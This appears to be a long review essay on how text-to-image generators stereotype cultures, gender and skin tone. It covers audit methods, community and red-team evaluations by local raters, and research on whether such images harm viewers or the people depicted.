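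Adding a category would only partly help. *Bias in the Picture* (2025), a set of test questions about news photographs, includes the label "Indigenous". A language model drafted the labels and five trained annotators checked them. But anyone who labels a stranger's ethnicity by appearance may rely on clothing, so a count based on such labels could exaggerate how often Indigenous people wear ceremonial dress.

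### Mostly "white", with medium skin

Some audits measure skin colour instead of race, or measure both. The Monk skin tone scale runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, DeepFace classified 95.9 percent of the people drawn by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as white, yet their average on the Monk scale was 5.14 for the prompt "a person". The corresponding figures for GPT Image 1.5 were 96.9 percent and 3.52. The two generators therefore differed clearly in skin tone even though DeepFace classified nearly the same share of their people as white.

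The 95.9 percent covers all four prompts in the study and the 5.14 covers only one, but this difference doesn't explain the disagreement. Only 65 of Gemini's 1,600 people were not classified as white. Even if all 65 came from the 400 pictures of "a person", 84 percent of those pictures would still show someone classified as white. The 5.14 average also doesn't come from mixing very light and very dark people, since the standard deviation was only 0.61.

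Both measures could be right, because people whom a classifier labels white vary in skin tone. But makeup and lighting also affect the measured colour. The study tried to correct for lighting by treating the brightest parts of the background as white and adjusting the colours to match. It then excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils, lips and facial hair, and calculated the main colour of the remaining skin. Blush and contouring still affected that colour, which may have influenced Gemini's results because nearly all of its pictures of "a person" showed women.

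The adjustment for lighting treats the brightest part of the background as white, so it can also distort the skin colour if that part is an orange sunset. The study cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted the apparent skin tone by more than one point on the Monk scale. A difference of 1.6 points between two generators could therefore come partly from the lighting and makeup in their images.

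### Asking a model about the picture

Face classifiers can't detect a headdress or a dirt road. For such features, researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a picture. A model used this way is often called a judge.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 scenes built around recorded stereotypes. For the scene "A person sprinting on a track field", a judge model classifies the generated picture as a better match for "Black person", "White person" or neither. Two judge models assessed the same pictures from the generator Qwen-Image. Qwen3-VL labeled 52.5 percent of them as showing the stereotype, while GPT-5.4 labeled 37.0 percent that way.

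The judges gave the same answer for 77 percent of the pictures and opposite answers for 0.8 percent. They differed mainly in how often they chose "neither", which GPT-5.4 did for 60 percent of the pictures. Both found the opposite of the stereotype in about 5 percent of the pictures or less, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size. These figures don't apply to prompts in general, because the team selected scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype.

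Twelve people also rated pictures from 100 of the scenes on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with Qwen3-VL's and 0.78 with those of another judge, Gemma-4, compared with 0.65 among the people. These are good results, but the correlations would be the same if a judge rated every picture one point too high. The ratings were also based on a different question from the one used for the 52.5 and 37.0 percent figures.

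To test whether a judge can detect a feature at all, the team asked Qwen-Image explicitly for the stereotype and for its opposite, and counted how often the judge recognised both. This happened in about half of the cases for gender, but in 7 percent or less for nationality. When prompts left nationality open, the judges labelled at least 86 percent of the pictures "neither". A low score for nationality stereotypes would therefore mean little, because the generator may not have drawn a recognisable difference or the judge may have missed it. The benchmark has only 35 nationality scenes, but this category is the closest to the national and cultural assumptions that many auditors try to measure.

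The choice of judge matters even more when the task requires cultural knowledge. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had judges choose the best of several pictures for each of 300 prompts about particular cultures, then compared their choices with human ratings. A model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) barely beat random choice and did worse than CLIP. A model twice that size did better than CLIP.

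Seo also repeated each choice with the pictures in a different order. The small judge's consistent choices were much better than random, so discarding the others was a sensible safeguard. With the larger judge, the same rule mostly discarded good choices, so a safeguard that works with one judge may fail after an upgrade.

Human checks of software measurements are often small. For *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), nine annotators reviewed 60 pictures, with at least three people reviewing each. With a sample that size, even 90 percent agreement between people and software would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

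### Looking for biases that nobody listed

All these methods need a researcher to decide what to look for. *OpenBias* (2024) automates that decision. A language model reads a collection of captions and proposes biases that might appear, along with a question and possible answers for each. The image generator then makes pictures from the captions, and a vision-language model answers the questions about them. The more the answers favour one option, the stronger the reported bias.

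The vision-language model in *OpenBias* agreed with FairFace on 92.8 percent of faces for gender, 72.3 percent for age and 55.9 percent for race. FairFace makes mistakes too, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but the result for race is poor. In a comparison with people, the system identified the same most common answer, and so the same main direction of bias, in 67 percent of cases.

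*AutoDebias* (2025) reports 91.6 percent accuracy for its own detector and 31.1 percent for *OpenBias*. The gap probably overstates the improvement because the *AutoDebias* team made the benchmark, annotators had removed ambiguous pictures, and *OpenBias* was not designed to detect some of the categories, such as "spiky hair" and "sleeve tattoo".

*OpenBias* can find only biases that its captions happen to trigger. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) also searches for prompts that expose bias. A language model writes a set of prompts, the generator draws pictures for each, and the system scores how biased the results are. The system keeps the prompts with the most biased results, has the language model alter them, adds some random new ones, and repeats. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also searches for prompts automatically,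 partly to find bias that remains after developers have tried to remove it.

To score a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse", *MineTheGap* has the language model write variations, such as a male nurse and a female nurse. CLIP then compares every variation with every picture. In simplified form:

score = (*V* + *P*) / (2 × average similarity)

*V* is the similarity between the worst-covered variation and the picture closest to it. *P* is the similarity between the picture that fits the variations worst and the variation closest to it. A lower score means more bias.

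Suppose the similarity is 0.30 when the gender matches and 0.20 when it doesn't. If every picture shows a woman, the closest picture to "a male nurse" scores 0.20, and the result is (0.20 + 0.30) / (2 × 0.25) = 1.0. If half the pictures show men, it is (0.30 + 0.30) / (2 × 0.25) = 1.2. But 14 women and one man would also give 1.2, because one male nurse is enough to cover that variation, so in this simple case the score drops when men are missing but not when they are rare.

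The team tested the score by ranking occupations from most to least biased and comparing the ranking with US employment statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method, but it fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when the team replaced CLIP with each of two similar models. The variations in this test covered only gender and race, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds unexpected biases. More encouragingly, the method found that FLUX.1 Schnell not only drew nurses mostly as women but often gave them face masks, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew most nurses in black and white.

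The results still depend on which variations the language model writes. If none of its variations of "a Native American at work" includes a business suit, the absence of suits won't lower the score. In *RAIGen*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of open-ended methods, and add that these methods mainly find features that appear too often rather than too rarely.

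*RAIGen* instead looks for rare features in the generator's internal state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this state into many separate features, each active in only some pictures. It then gives every feature a score:

score = distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

Distinctiveness measures how much pictures with a feature differ from the average picture. Distinctiveness and frequency both run from 0 to 1. A feature with a distinctiveness of 0.8 scores 0.76 if its frequency is 0.05, but only 0.08 if its frequency is 0.90. Researchers then look at the pictures in which a high-scoring feature is most active. For doctors, examples of what these pictures show include women and people in suits.

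This method might show that a generator occasionally draws a Native American accountant in a suit, but not that it never does, because the method's definition of a rare feature excludes anything with a probability of zero. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders, and it uses CLIP to measure distinctiveness.

### When the detector shares the assumption

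Like CLIP, a vision-language model may share the assumption that researchers want to measure. *OpenBias* acknowledges that its method inherits the biases of the models it uses.

In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues measured such biases with photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects had stated their own pronouns and ancestry. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69 percent of the subjects who used "he" and 38 percent of those who used "she". It was also more likely to label a scene as rural if the person in it had African or Asian ancestry. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, got pronouns wrong five times as often for subjects who used "she" as for those who used "he".

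Errors like these can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose 20 percent of the pictures for each of two countries are rural, and the detector finds 90 percent of those. If it also labels 5 percent of the other pictures as rural for one country and 15 percent for the other, the audit reports:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30

The 8-point gap comes entirely from the detector. A second detector may not help confirm the result if it was trained on similar images.

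Asking a vision-language model about its assumptions can miss some of them. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) describes a more indirect method, used with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model saw two generated faces that differed in one adjustable feature and chose the one that better fit a word such as "trustworthy". The model then compared the chosen face with a new one, and this continued for 2,000 rounds. The chosen faces show what the model associates with the word, including some associations that direct questions had not revealed. However, the generator FLUX produced all the faces, so the method can't reveal an association with a kind of face that FLUX doesn't produce.

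A better safeguard is to measure the detector's errors separately for each group, using photographs of people who have described themselves, and then correct each group's figure. Such photographs are expensive. Xiang and colleagues paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and released 10,318 of them. Including about $450,000 in fixed costs for quality checks, legal work and a data platform, they spent about $74 per released picture, not counting the team's own time. The collection can help measure a detector's errors, but not how often people in a country wear traditional dress, because the participants chose which pictures of themselves to send in.

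## Who can tell that an image is wrong?

People who know a culture well notice mistakes in generated images that outsiders and software can miss. But they often disagree about which mistakes matter, and knowing a country doesn't mean knowing every people or region in it.

Anyone can see that a hand with six fingers is wrong, but a viewer has to know a culture to notice mistakes in how it is shown. If a generator draws a family eating breakfast in embroidered robes, a viewer will see a problem only if they know that the family's culture reserves such robes for weddings. The same is true of a hat that is too wide, or a dress with a pattern that belongs to a neighbouring people.

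### The Sámi hat

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) collected 300 cultural items from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, festivals, buildings and famous people. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 each drew every item. For each item and generator, the study hired three people with the nationality of the item's country, which produced 2,700 surveys.

One item was the headwear of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a woman in a patterned hat with fur on top. Three Finnish raters scored how likely they would be to find such an item in Finland, giving the picture an average of 2 out of 5. They objected to the fabric, the colours, the width of the hat and the position of the fur. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, gave it 5 out of 5 and described the designs as consistent with Sámi textiles.

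The study matched raters by nationality and doesn't report whether any of the three were Sámi. Two of them also objected that the woman did not look northern European, so the low score partly reflects their idea of what a Sámi person looks like.

Gemini made a similar mistake with a picture of Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival. It rated the image 5 out of 5 because the woman wore Korean dress. Korean raters noticed red lanterns and a hairstyle that looked Chinese, and gave it an average of 1.67. Across the whole set, the rank correlation between Gemini's ratings and human ratings was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the generator. Some of that mismatch is probably noise, since each human score is the average of three people's ratings, but it is still another reason not to rely on automated audits alone.

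Local raters can miss errors too. For an item called *Zwölf Glaubensartikel* ("Twelve Articles of Faith"), a generator drew a forest. The raters did not know the item, thought the forest could be in their own country, and gave the image 4.7 out of 5.

### Accuracy, stereotype and offence

Rege and colleagues asked raters to score each picture's accuracy from 1 to 5 in several ways, including how likely it was to show the named item and how closely it resembled four real photographs. In separate questions, raters used the same scale to score how offensive the picture was and how far it reflected stereotypes about their country.

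The final survey gave raters no examples of offensive images, but it illustrated "stereotypical" with pictures because people in a pilot study had understood the word in very different ways. Some showed criminals as Black men, modern African cities as slums and ordinary Palestinians as militants. These blatant examples may have led raters to give low scores to milder stereotypes, such as festive clothes on an ordinary day.

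Average ratings, from Rege and colleagues (1 = not at all, 5 = a lot):

| Generator | Offence, Global North | Stereotype, Global North | Offence, Global South | Stereotype, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.29 | 1.75 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| FLUX.1 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.82 |

Stereotype scores were higher than offence scores in every row, but only the stereotype question came with examples, so the two levels are hard to compare. The changes between generators are more informative. For items from the Global North, FLUX.1 scored 0.21 higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on stereotypes but 0.06 lower on offence, so someone who measured only offence would have concluded that the pictures had slightly improved.

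In the Global South, by contrast, both scores were lower for the newer generators. The rise in the North is also uncertain. With 123 items and three raters for each, its margin of error is roughly 0.17, even if we treat every rating as independent. The study doesn't report whether the pictures raters found most stereotypical were also the ones they found most offensive.

### Groups from eight countries

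*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 34 people about the original plan to turn a long list of cultural features into a standard test. Participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test. People in the workshops often felt that a picture was wrong but couldn't explain why, like one woman from Switzerland who called the pictures "kind of off".

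The team instead developed a method based on small groups. Evaluators describe their background and agree on fixed prompts, then write down what they expect the pictures to show. They generate at least three pictures per prompt, rate each one against those expectations, and discuss the results with others from the same culture.

The team tried this with groups from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each group had a member of the research team and outside evaluators, 16 of them across all the groups. They used Gemini to make 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts per country.

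The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. In five of the eight groups, people repeatedly said that the clothes came from their culture but were too elaborate or out of date. Pakistani evaluators, for example, thought the shalwar kameez, the national dress, looked like a theatrical costume.

One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. The two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated its coherence 5 and 4 out of 5, while the only German-speaking one gave it 1. A panel of only French-speaking Swiss evaluators would have passed the picture.

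### Would stereotypes hurt tourism?

Ugandan evaluators considered 60 percent of their pictures demeaning, the highest share of any group. The pictures showed rural scenes and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator objected to grass-thatched huts in 2025, and another feared that such pictures would discourage visitors and damage the economy.

The Swiss group reached the opposite conclusion. They found stereotypes in every picture but considered none of them demeaning. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

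Both groups could be right, because a picture of poverty and a picture of an ideal holiday destination may affect visitors differently. The study did not measure actual tourism, so these are only the participants' predictions. Kiden and colleagues also point to the role of power. Swiss participants felt that their country had more control over how others see it, and they were less concerned.

The Swiss ratings are clearer evidence than the averages in *CuRe* that people can recognise a stereotype without finding it insulting, but they come from only three people.

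### When members disagree

Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when people agree perfectly, 0.5 when they disagree half as much as they would by chance, and negative when they disagree more than they would by chance. Averaged over seven questions, alpha ranged from −0.06 for the Nigerian group to 0.53 for the Pakistani group.

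The Swiss average of 0.29 is misleading because it includes scores of 1.00 on the questions about stereotypes and demeaning content, where every evaluator gave the same answer for every picture. When answers don't vary, chance disagreement is zero, so the formula is undefined. Without those two questions, the average is 0.01.

The groups were too small to show why people disagreed. In the Nigerian group, the only woman found some pictures demeaning that the two men did not, but she was also the only member still living in Nigeria. In the South Korean group, only the youngest member objected to the way double eyelids appeared in several pictures, which she associated with harmful beauty standards. Irish participants living abroad reacted more negatively to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard abroad.

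Some people also welcome traditional or familiar images, which sometimes made evaluators living abroad feel nostalgic. In one workshop, a South African participant thought a picture of children in a Congolese village reflected daily life in rural Africa, while a British participant disliked how regimented the children looked.

Other disagreements come from the survey itself. In *CuRe*, a generator drew a fjord landscape when asked for a *Hardangerbunad*, a traditional Norwegian costume. Two raters agreed that the picture didn't show the costume, but one gave it 1 out of 5 and the other gave it 5, apparently because the landscape was typically Norwegian. Another rater called a picture of cowboy hats accurate but gave it 1, probably after misreading the scale.

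Averages hide these differences. The Swiss scores of 5, 4 and 1 average 3.3, which suggests a mediocre picture, although one person had identified a definite mistake. The origin of a garment is factual, so a single well-informed rater can be right when the majority is wrong. People can reasonably disagree about whether a picture is demeaning, so a split vote on that question may be the most accurate result.

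### Looking for failures in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) organised red teaming with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. After training workshops, students wrote prompts, looked at 12 pictures for each and submitted the ones they considered harmful. They found 26,139 examples from about 20,500 different prompts.

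Mistakes that people reported, from Rastogi and colleagues:

| Kind | Subject of the prompt | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The Hindu goddess Saraswati | A guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena |
| Erasure | An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery | A white man operating on a sheep |
| Stereotyping | A bride at an Indian wedding | Only North Indian ceremonies |
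| Demeaning content | Everyday streets, homes and workplaces | Dirt and poverty |
| Broken custom | Indian children greeting elders respectfully | A handshake instead of touching the elder's feet |

The Ewe are a people in Ghana, but the generator apparently treated "Ewe" as the word for a female sheep. Most viewers would notice something wrong in that image. Far fewer would question the handshake, because it looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the custom.

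Erasure, in which a generic or Western object replaces a local one, was the most frequent problem in the students' written comments. The team analysed comments from people who had chosen "Other" on the submission form, and left out Nigeria because it had so few of these comments. The form already had a box for stereotypes, which was the most common choice overall, so the comments can't show whether erasure is more common than stereotyping.

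The number of examples doesn't measure how often generators fail either, because the students were looking for bad pictures and the dataset leaves out the ones they found acceptable. The organisers also discouraged short prompts such as "Indian man", because the problems with them were already well known. This made the collection more varied but left fewer simple prompts, which are the best way to find a generator's defaults.

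In some submissions, the objection was to a scene that the prompt had requested. One prompt asked for Ga fishermen in Ghana fishing on a Tuesday, which breaks a local taboo. A picture of fishermen would normally look the same on any day, so the objection is to the request, not to an assumption the generator added. Local judges can explain both kinds of problem, but researchers studying cultural assumptions need to count them separately.

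### Who does the work?

Community evaluation takes money and time. Rastogi and colleagues gave the universities enough to pay each participant and supervisor an average of $120 to $150. For the 524 participants the researchers could identify, that comes to about $63,000 to $79,000, or roughly $2.40 to $3 per example, not counting supervisors and other staff. The work can also be distressing, since the students were looking for violent and sexual content as well as cultural mistakes. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39 percent of the students used the service.

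Participants in the workshops held by Kiden and colleagues suggested that developers set up channels for cultural experts to report and explain mistakes. They also wanted companies to hire such experts, and worried that communities might lose control of their cultural data. If companies didn't pay for the reports, they would be relying on free work from the people their products misrepresent. Many of these people already do extra work as users. For example, a Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of Rohingya culture.

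The results also go out of date. *Going PLACES* appeared in 2026, but the generators it tested included Imagen 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion no newer than XL, which came out in 2023. Its examples still show what local people notice, but they don't show how often current products make the same mistakes.

### Combining local knowledge with counting

None of the three studies asked outsiders to rate the same pictures as insiders. The Swiss lederhosen and the unfamiliar German-titled item suggest that local knowledge matters, but a direct comparison would show how much. Such a study could also mix in real photographs without identifying them. If insiders called many of the photographs stereotypical, some of their criticism would not be specific to generated images.

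The raters should come from different regions and generations within a culture, and the study should report who they are, as Kiden and colleagues recommend. Raters should judge accuracy, stereotypes and offence separately, with clear examples, and the study should report their disagreements as well as the averages. It also needs a question about whether anyone should generate the picture at all, because some Indigenous critics would object to even an accurate one.

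Local experts can help check a large set of pictures without inspecting every one. For the headwear in *CuRe*, paid Sámi evaluators from several areas could first identify the features that make a hat right or wrong. Software or trained assistants could then check hundreds of pictures from ordinary prompts for those features, and the evaluators could review a sample of the results. Researchers could repeat these checks cheaply for each new generator, but they would still need the evaluators to look for mistakes that the original list of features didn't cover.

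## What harm is done if nobody is offended?

Generated images can change what people believe about a group right after viewing, even if the images offend nobody. There is much less evidence that the change lasts. The best evidence of harm to the people depicted comes from sports mascots, films and altered photographs, not from generated images.

### The case against worrying

Stereotyped signs make a picture easy to read. A Native American accountant in a suit may look like any other accountant, so a user who typed "Native American" might think the generator had ignored the words. Beadwork or a feather removes that doubt. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) found that rewriting prompts reduced stereotypical bias by 61 percent for prompts about places and cultures and by 69 percent for prompts about jobs, but often made the pictures more generic.

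A typical image can also be accurate. Baum and Villasenor (2024) point out in *Rendering misrepresentation* that realistic street scenes of Reykjavik and Tokyo have to reflect who lives in each city.

Many users seem to agree. For *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) asked 525 people in the United States how generators should show women and men in different jobs. Of these, 44 percent chose the real proportions, 32 percent chose equal numbers, 18 percent said it didn't matter, and 4 percent wanted pictures that went against the stereotype.

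A sceptic can add that a picture of one bearded man is not a claim about other men. Photographers, advertisers and film studios relied on the same clichés long before image generators existed, so a designer who buys a stock photograph instead may get much the same picture.

These are good reasons to let a generator draw a headdress when somebody wants one, but they don't justify exaggeration. Only 1.3 percent of the people in Sim's survey preferred pictures that exaggerated real differences between women and men. Legibility is no reason to put feathers on a person the prompt describes as wearing a cap, and a cliché isn't harmless just because it is old.

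### Six bearded men

A handful of generated pictures can mislead people, even if a single one may not. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered experiments with US residents, each using six generated pictures. In one, some participants saw six Middle Eastern men who all had beards, as Stable Diffusion XL tends to draw them, while others saw six with varying amounts of facial hair. Both groups then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards, as did 135 other people who saw no pictures.

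Pictures of six bearded men raised the estimates above those of the group that saw no pictures, and the varied set lowered them. The same happened with head coverings on Middle Eastern women, and with the share of men among accountants, mathematicians and tailors. In the fourth experiment, pictures of six white chefs, dietitians or journalists did not significantly raise estimates of how many people in that job are white, but a racially mixed set lowered them. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than an artist made no significant difference.

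These pictures are close to the kind that merely seem "off", since a picture of a man with a beard need not insult anyone. But participants gave their estimates immediately after describing each man's facial hair, which drew their attention to it, and some may have treated the six pictures as a hint. The team also counts a lower estimate as less biased, which is correct only if people's estimates were too high to begin with.

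Sim and colleagues found no such effect on a different measure. In their first study, 833 participants used a simulated generator that showed four pictures for each of 12 jobs. They then took an implicit association test of how strongly they linked men with brilliance. People who saw only stereotypical pictures, such as four male physicists, scored 0.18, while people who saw only neutral objects, such as DVDs, scored 0.20. The difference was not statistically significant, and participants' stated beliefs did not change either.

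Pictures that reversed the stereotype lowered the score to 0.10 in the first study. In the second, the score was significantly lower only than that of people who had seen no pictures, and in the third, the effect disappeared.

People who had seen no stereotyped pictures already strongly linked men with brilliance, so 48 more examples may have had little effect. Many Americans probably know less about how Middle Eastern men look, which would give six pictures more influence. This could explain why the two results differ, but the studies also measured different things. The image-search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues found a small immediate change in stated beliefs, which is closer to AlDahoul's result.

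In Sim's first two studies, people who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views. That might be a long-term effect of the pictures, or people with such views might use generators more.

### Choosing from what the generator offers

Users rarely publish every image they generate, so their choices could filter out the stereotypes. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) tested this in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. They collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva, and found that the generators exaggerated sex and racial stereotypes. They then ran five preregistered experiments in which 2,994 US adults chose among pictures.

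Participants were more likely to choose a stereotypical option when more of the options were stereotypical. This would happen even if they chose at random. If three of four pictures show a male engineer, a user who doesn't care about the engineer's gender will pick a man 75 percent of the time. The participants' existing biases also influenced their choices.

Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid those they saw as harmful, but it did not make them choose fewer of those they saw as harmless. Offering fewer stereotypical pictures reduced both biased choices and biased beliefs.

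The distinction matters for cultural assumptions because most of them look harmless, at least to outsiders. A user who has read a warning about stereotypes may reject a picture of a criminal but still accept a sombrero, a grass hut or a kitchen that looks North American. This is an inference, because the experiments covered sex and race, not national dress or houses. If it holds, warnings will work worst for the assumptions people are least likely to notice.

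### Mascots and Pocahontas

A flattering picture can still affect the people it depicts. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses*, Fryberg, Markus and colleagues (2008) studied how Native American students reacted to familiar images of Native people, including Disney's Pocahontas and Chief Wahoo, the cartoon mascot of the Cleveland Indians baseball team.

In the first study, with 48 high school students, about 80 percent of the words that students associated with either character were positive. For a list of statistics about suicide, alcoholism and dropping out of school, the figure was 8 percent. The next three studies compared students who saw such material with a control group that did not. The team reported the differences as Cohen's *d*:

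*d* = difference between the two averages / standard deviation

In the second study, the *d* of 1.34 for Chief Wahoo corresponds to about 0.6 points on a five-point scale of self-esteem.

How far scores fell below those of the control group (Cohen's *d*), from Fryberg and colleagues:

| Measure | Students | Chief Wahoo | Pocahontas | Negative statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 71 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
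| Worth of their community | 150 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Goals for work or study | 179 | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |

The images that students described positively lowered self-esteem at least as much as openly negative statistics did, though the results for the statistics were only marginally significant. In the last study, two other mascots also reduced the share of students' expectations for the coming year that were about work or study. An advertisement for the American Indian College Fund, which showed a young Native woman in front of microscopes, did not reduce it.

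The self-esteem study had only about 18 students per group, and small studies often overestimate effects. Also, before seeing Chief Wahoo, students read that most people know little about American Indians beyond mascots. The control group read a neutral sentence and saw no picture, so the reminder alone could have caused the lower self-esteem. The last study is better on this point because the advertisement came with the same questions as the mascots and had no such effect.

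Fryberg and colleagues think the problem is a lack of alternative portrayals rather than negative content. They cite a count of characters on US prime-time television in 2002, in which 6 of 1,488 were American Indian. Soeder also attributed the influence of the few images in circulation to this scarcity. Fryberg's team adds that such images can limit what Native people expect of themselves.

An image can also affect people who don't object to it. Fryberg told The Observer (2014), a student newspaper, that Native participants who approved of mascots had a lower sense of their community's worth than those who disapproved. She suggested that disagreeing with a stereotype gives people some protection. However, the researchers could not assign approval at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

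Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. Testimony published by the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs cites a 2010 study by Fryberg and a colleague with similar results, and a 2004 study in which mascots increased anxiety and depression. Estus, writing in Indian Country Today, describes a research review that reached similar conclusions, but Fryberg was one of its three authors.

Effects on other viewers are more mixed. *Exposure to American Indian mascots activates stereotypes* (2016) describes research by Justin Angle and colleagues in which such images strengthened stereotypes, although a viewer's political identity may predict how much. Removing the images doesn't necessarily reverse the effect. *Bias against Native Americans spikes when mascots are removed* (2021) reports a backlash and recommends preparing for it with programmes to reduce prejudice.

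These findings carry over to generated images only in part. Chief Wahoo and a generated office worker in feathers both present Native people through a few old symbols, and the office worker adds to the same narrow range of images. But a team displays its mascot for years, while a generated picture may appear only once. Mascots are also caricatures, and many people find them offensive. In a study of Native attitudes, 60 percent of young people did, according to University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants*. The College Fund result suggests that a generator could avoid the harm by drawing Native scientists as scientists.

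### Slim women and body image

Image generators usually draw women as young and slim, and social media now has many invented influencers who look that way. According to Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), Brooke Bennett, who directs a body-image laboratory at Clemson University, found with colleagues that AI-generated pictures lowered people's satisfaction with their bodies even when they knew the pictures came from AI. Bennett suggests that viewers still worry about what other people will expect them to look like. The result fits AlDahoul's finding that an AI label made no difference.

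Surveys of users are harder to interpret. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* divided 302 children in Mexico by their exposure to generative AI. Average body satisfaction was 3.0 in the least exposed group and 2.1 in the most exposed. Unhappy children may be more drawn to tools that alter their appearance, so the gap doesn't show that AI caused the dissatisfaction.

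The much larger body of research on photographs and other media gives reason for caution. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies that found an average correlation of only 0.07 between media exposure and women's body dissatisfaction, which corresponds to about 0.5 percent of the variation in dissatisfaction between women. Among women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies, the correlation was 0.26, or about 7 percent of the variation. A second meta-analysis found almost no average effect (*d* = 0.03) but a larger one in groups at risk of an eating disorder (*d* = 0.34).

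Averages can therefore hide harm to the most vulnerable viewers. They can also miss a change in what people consider normal. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception* reports two experiments, with 90 and 96 participants, in which women saw photographs of the same bodies, either altered to look underweight or overweight or left at a normal weight. After 15 minutes, women who had seen the underweight versions judged other people's bodies to be larger than the other groups did, and were less satisfied with their own size.

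A follow-up, *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception*, had 93 women look at such pictures for five minutes twice a day for a week. As in the earlier experiment, their view of other people's bodies changed, but the researchers found no evidence that the women's satisfaction with their own size did. Repeated exposure may change the standard by which women judge others without making most of them unhappier with their own bodies. Both experiments used underweight bodies, and the average generated woman may not be as thin.

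### Will the pictures become narrower?

A common worry is that generated pictures will spread across the web, enter the training data of later models, and make those models more stereotyped. Porikli and Porikli raise this as a possibility, not a finding.

For the loop to work, a generator must exaggerate its training data. In the invented example used earlier to explain guidance, half of the training pictures captioned "Native American" showed feathers, but 99 percent of the generated ones did. If generated pictures make up 20 percent of the next training set, the share with feathers becomes:

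0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 99% = 59.8%

If the generator had drawn feathers only half the time, the share would have stayed at 50 percent. The result also depends on how many generated pictures people publish and how many the next developer filters out.

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by replacing 20 to 100 percent of the pictures in a training set with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used about 2.8 million captioned pictures to train versions of CLIP, and also trained models that write captions. They measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Contrary to their expectations, bias rose in some tests and fell in others.

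The team suggests two explanations. The generated pictures may have had much the same biases as the originals, and blurry generated faces may have kept the models from learning much about people's appearance. The training set was also about 130 times smaller than the original CLIP's.

Another possible reason is that the team used the original captions as prompts. Seshadri and colleagues found that such captions amplify gender imbalances much less than short prompts do. People who publish generated pictures probably use short prompts more often, so the experiment may understate the risk. The team also ran only one round and did not train a new image generator.

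Successive generators don't show a steady trend either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations to compare four generations of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion XL had a stronger gender skew than the older version 1.5 and the newer version 3 Medium. Developers changed much besides the training pictures between versions, so the comparison can't show whether generated data had an effect.

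Pictures can become less varied without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one model described a picture and another drew a new one from the description, over and over. A small test that began with text produced pictures of mostly young, light-skinned people who looked female, in line with the drift in the paper's larger experiments. Such drift could matter wherever software passes pictures and descriptions between models, though it differs from the process that Porikli and Porikli describe.

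### What the sceptic has to concede

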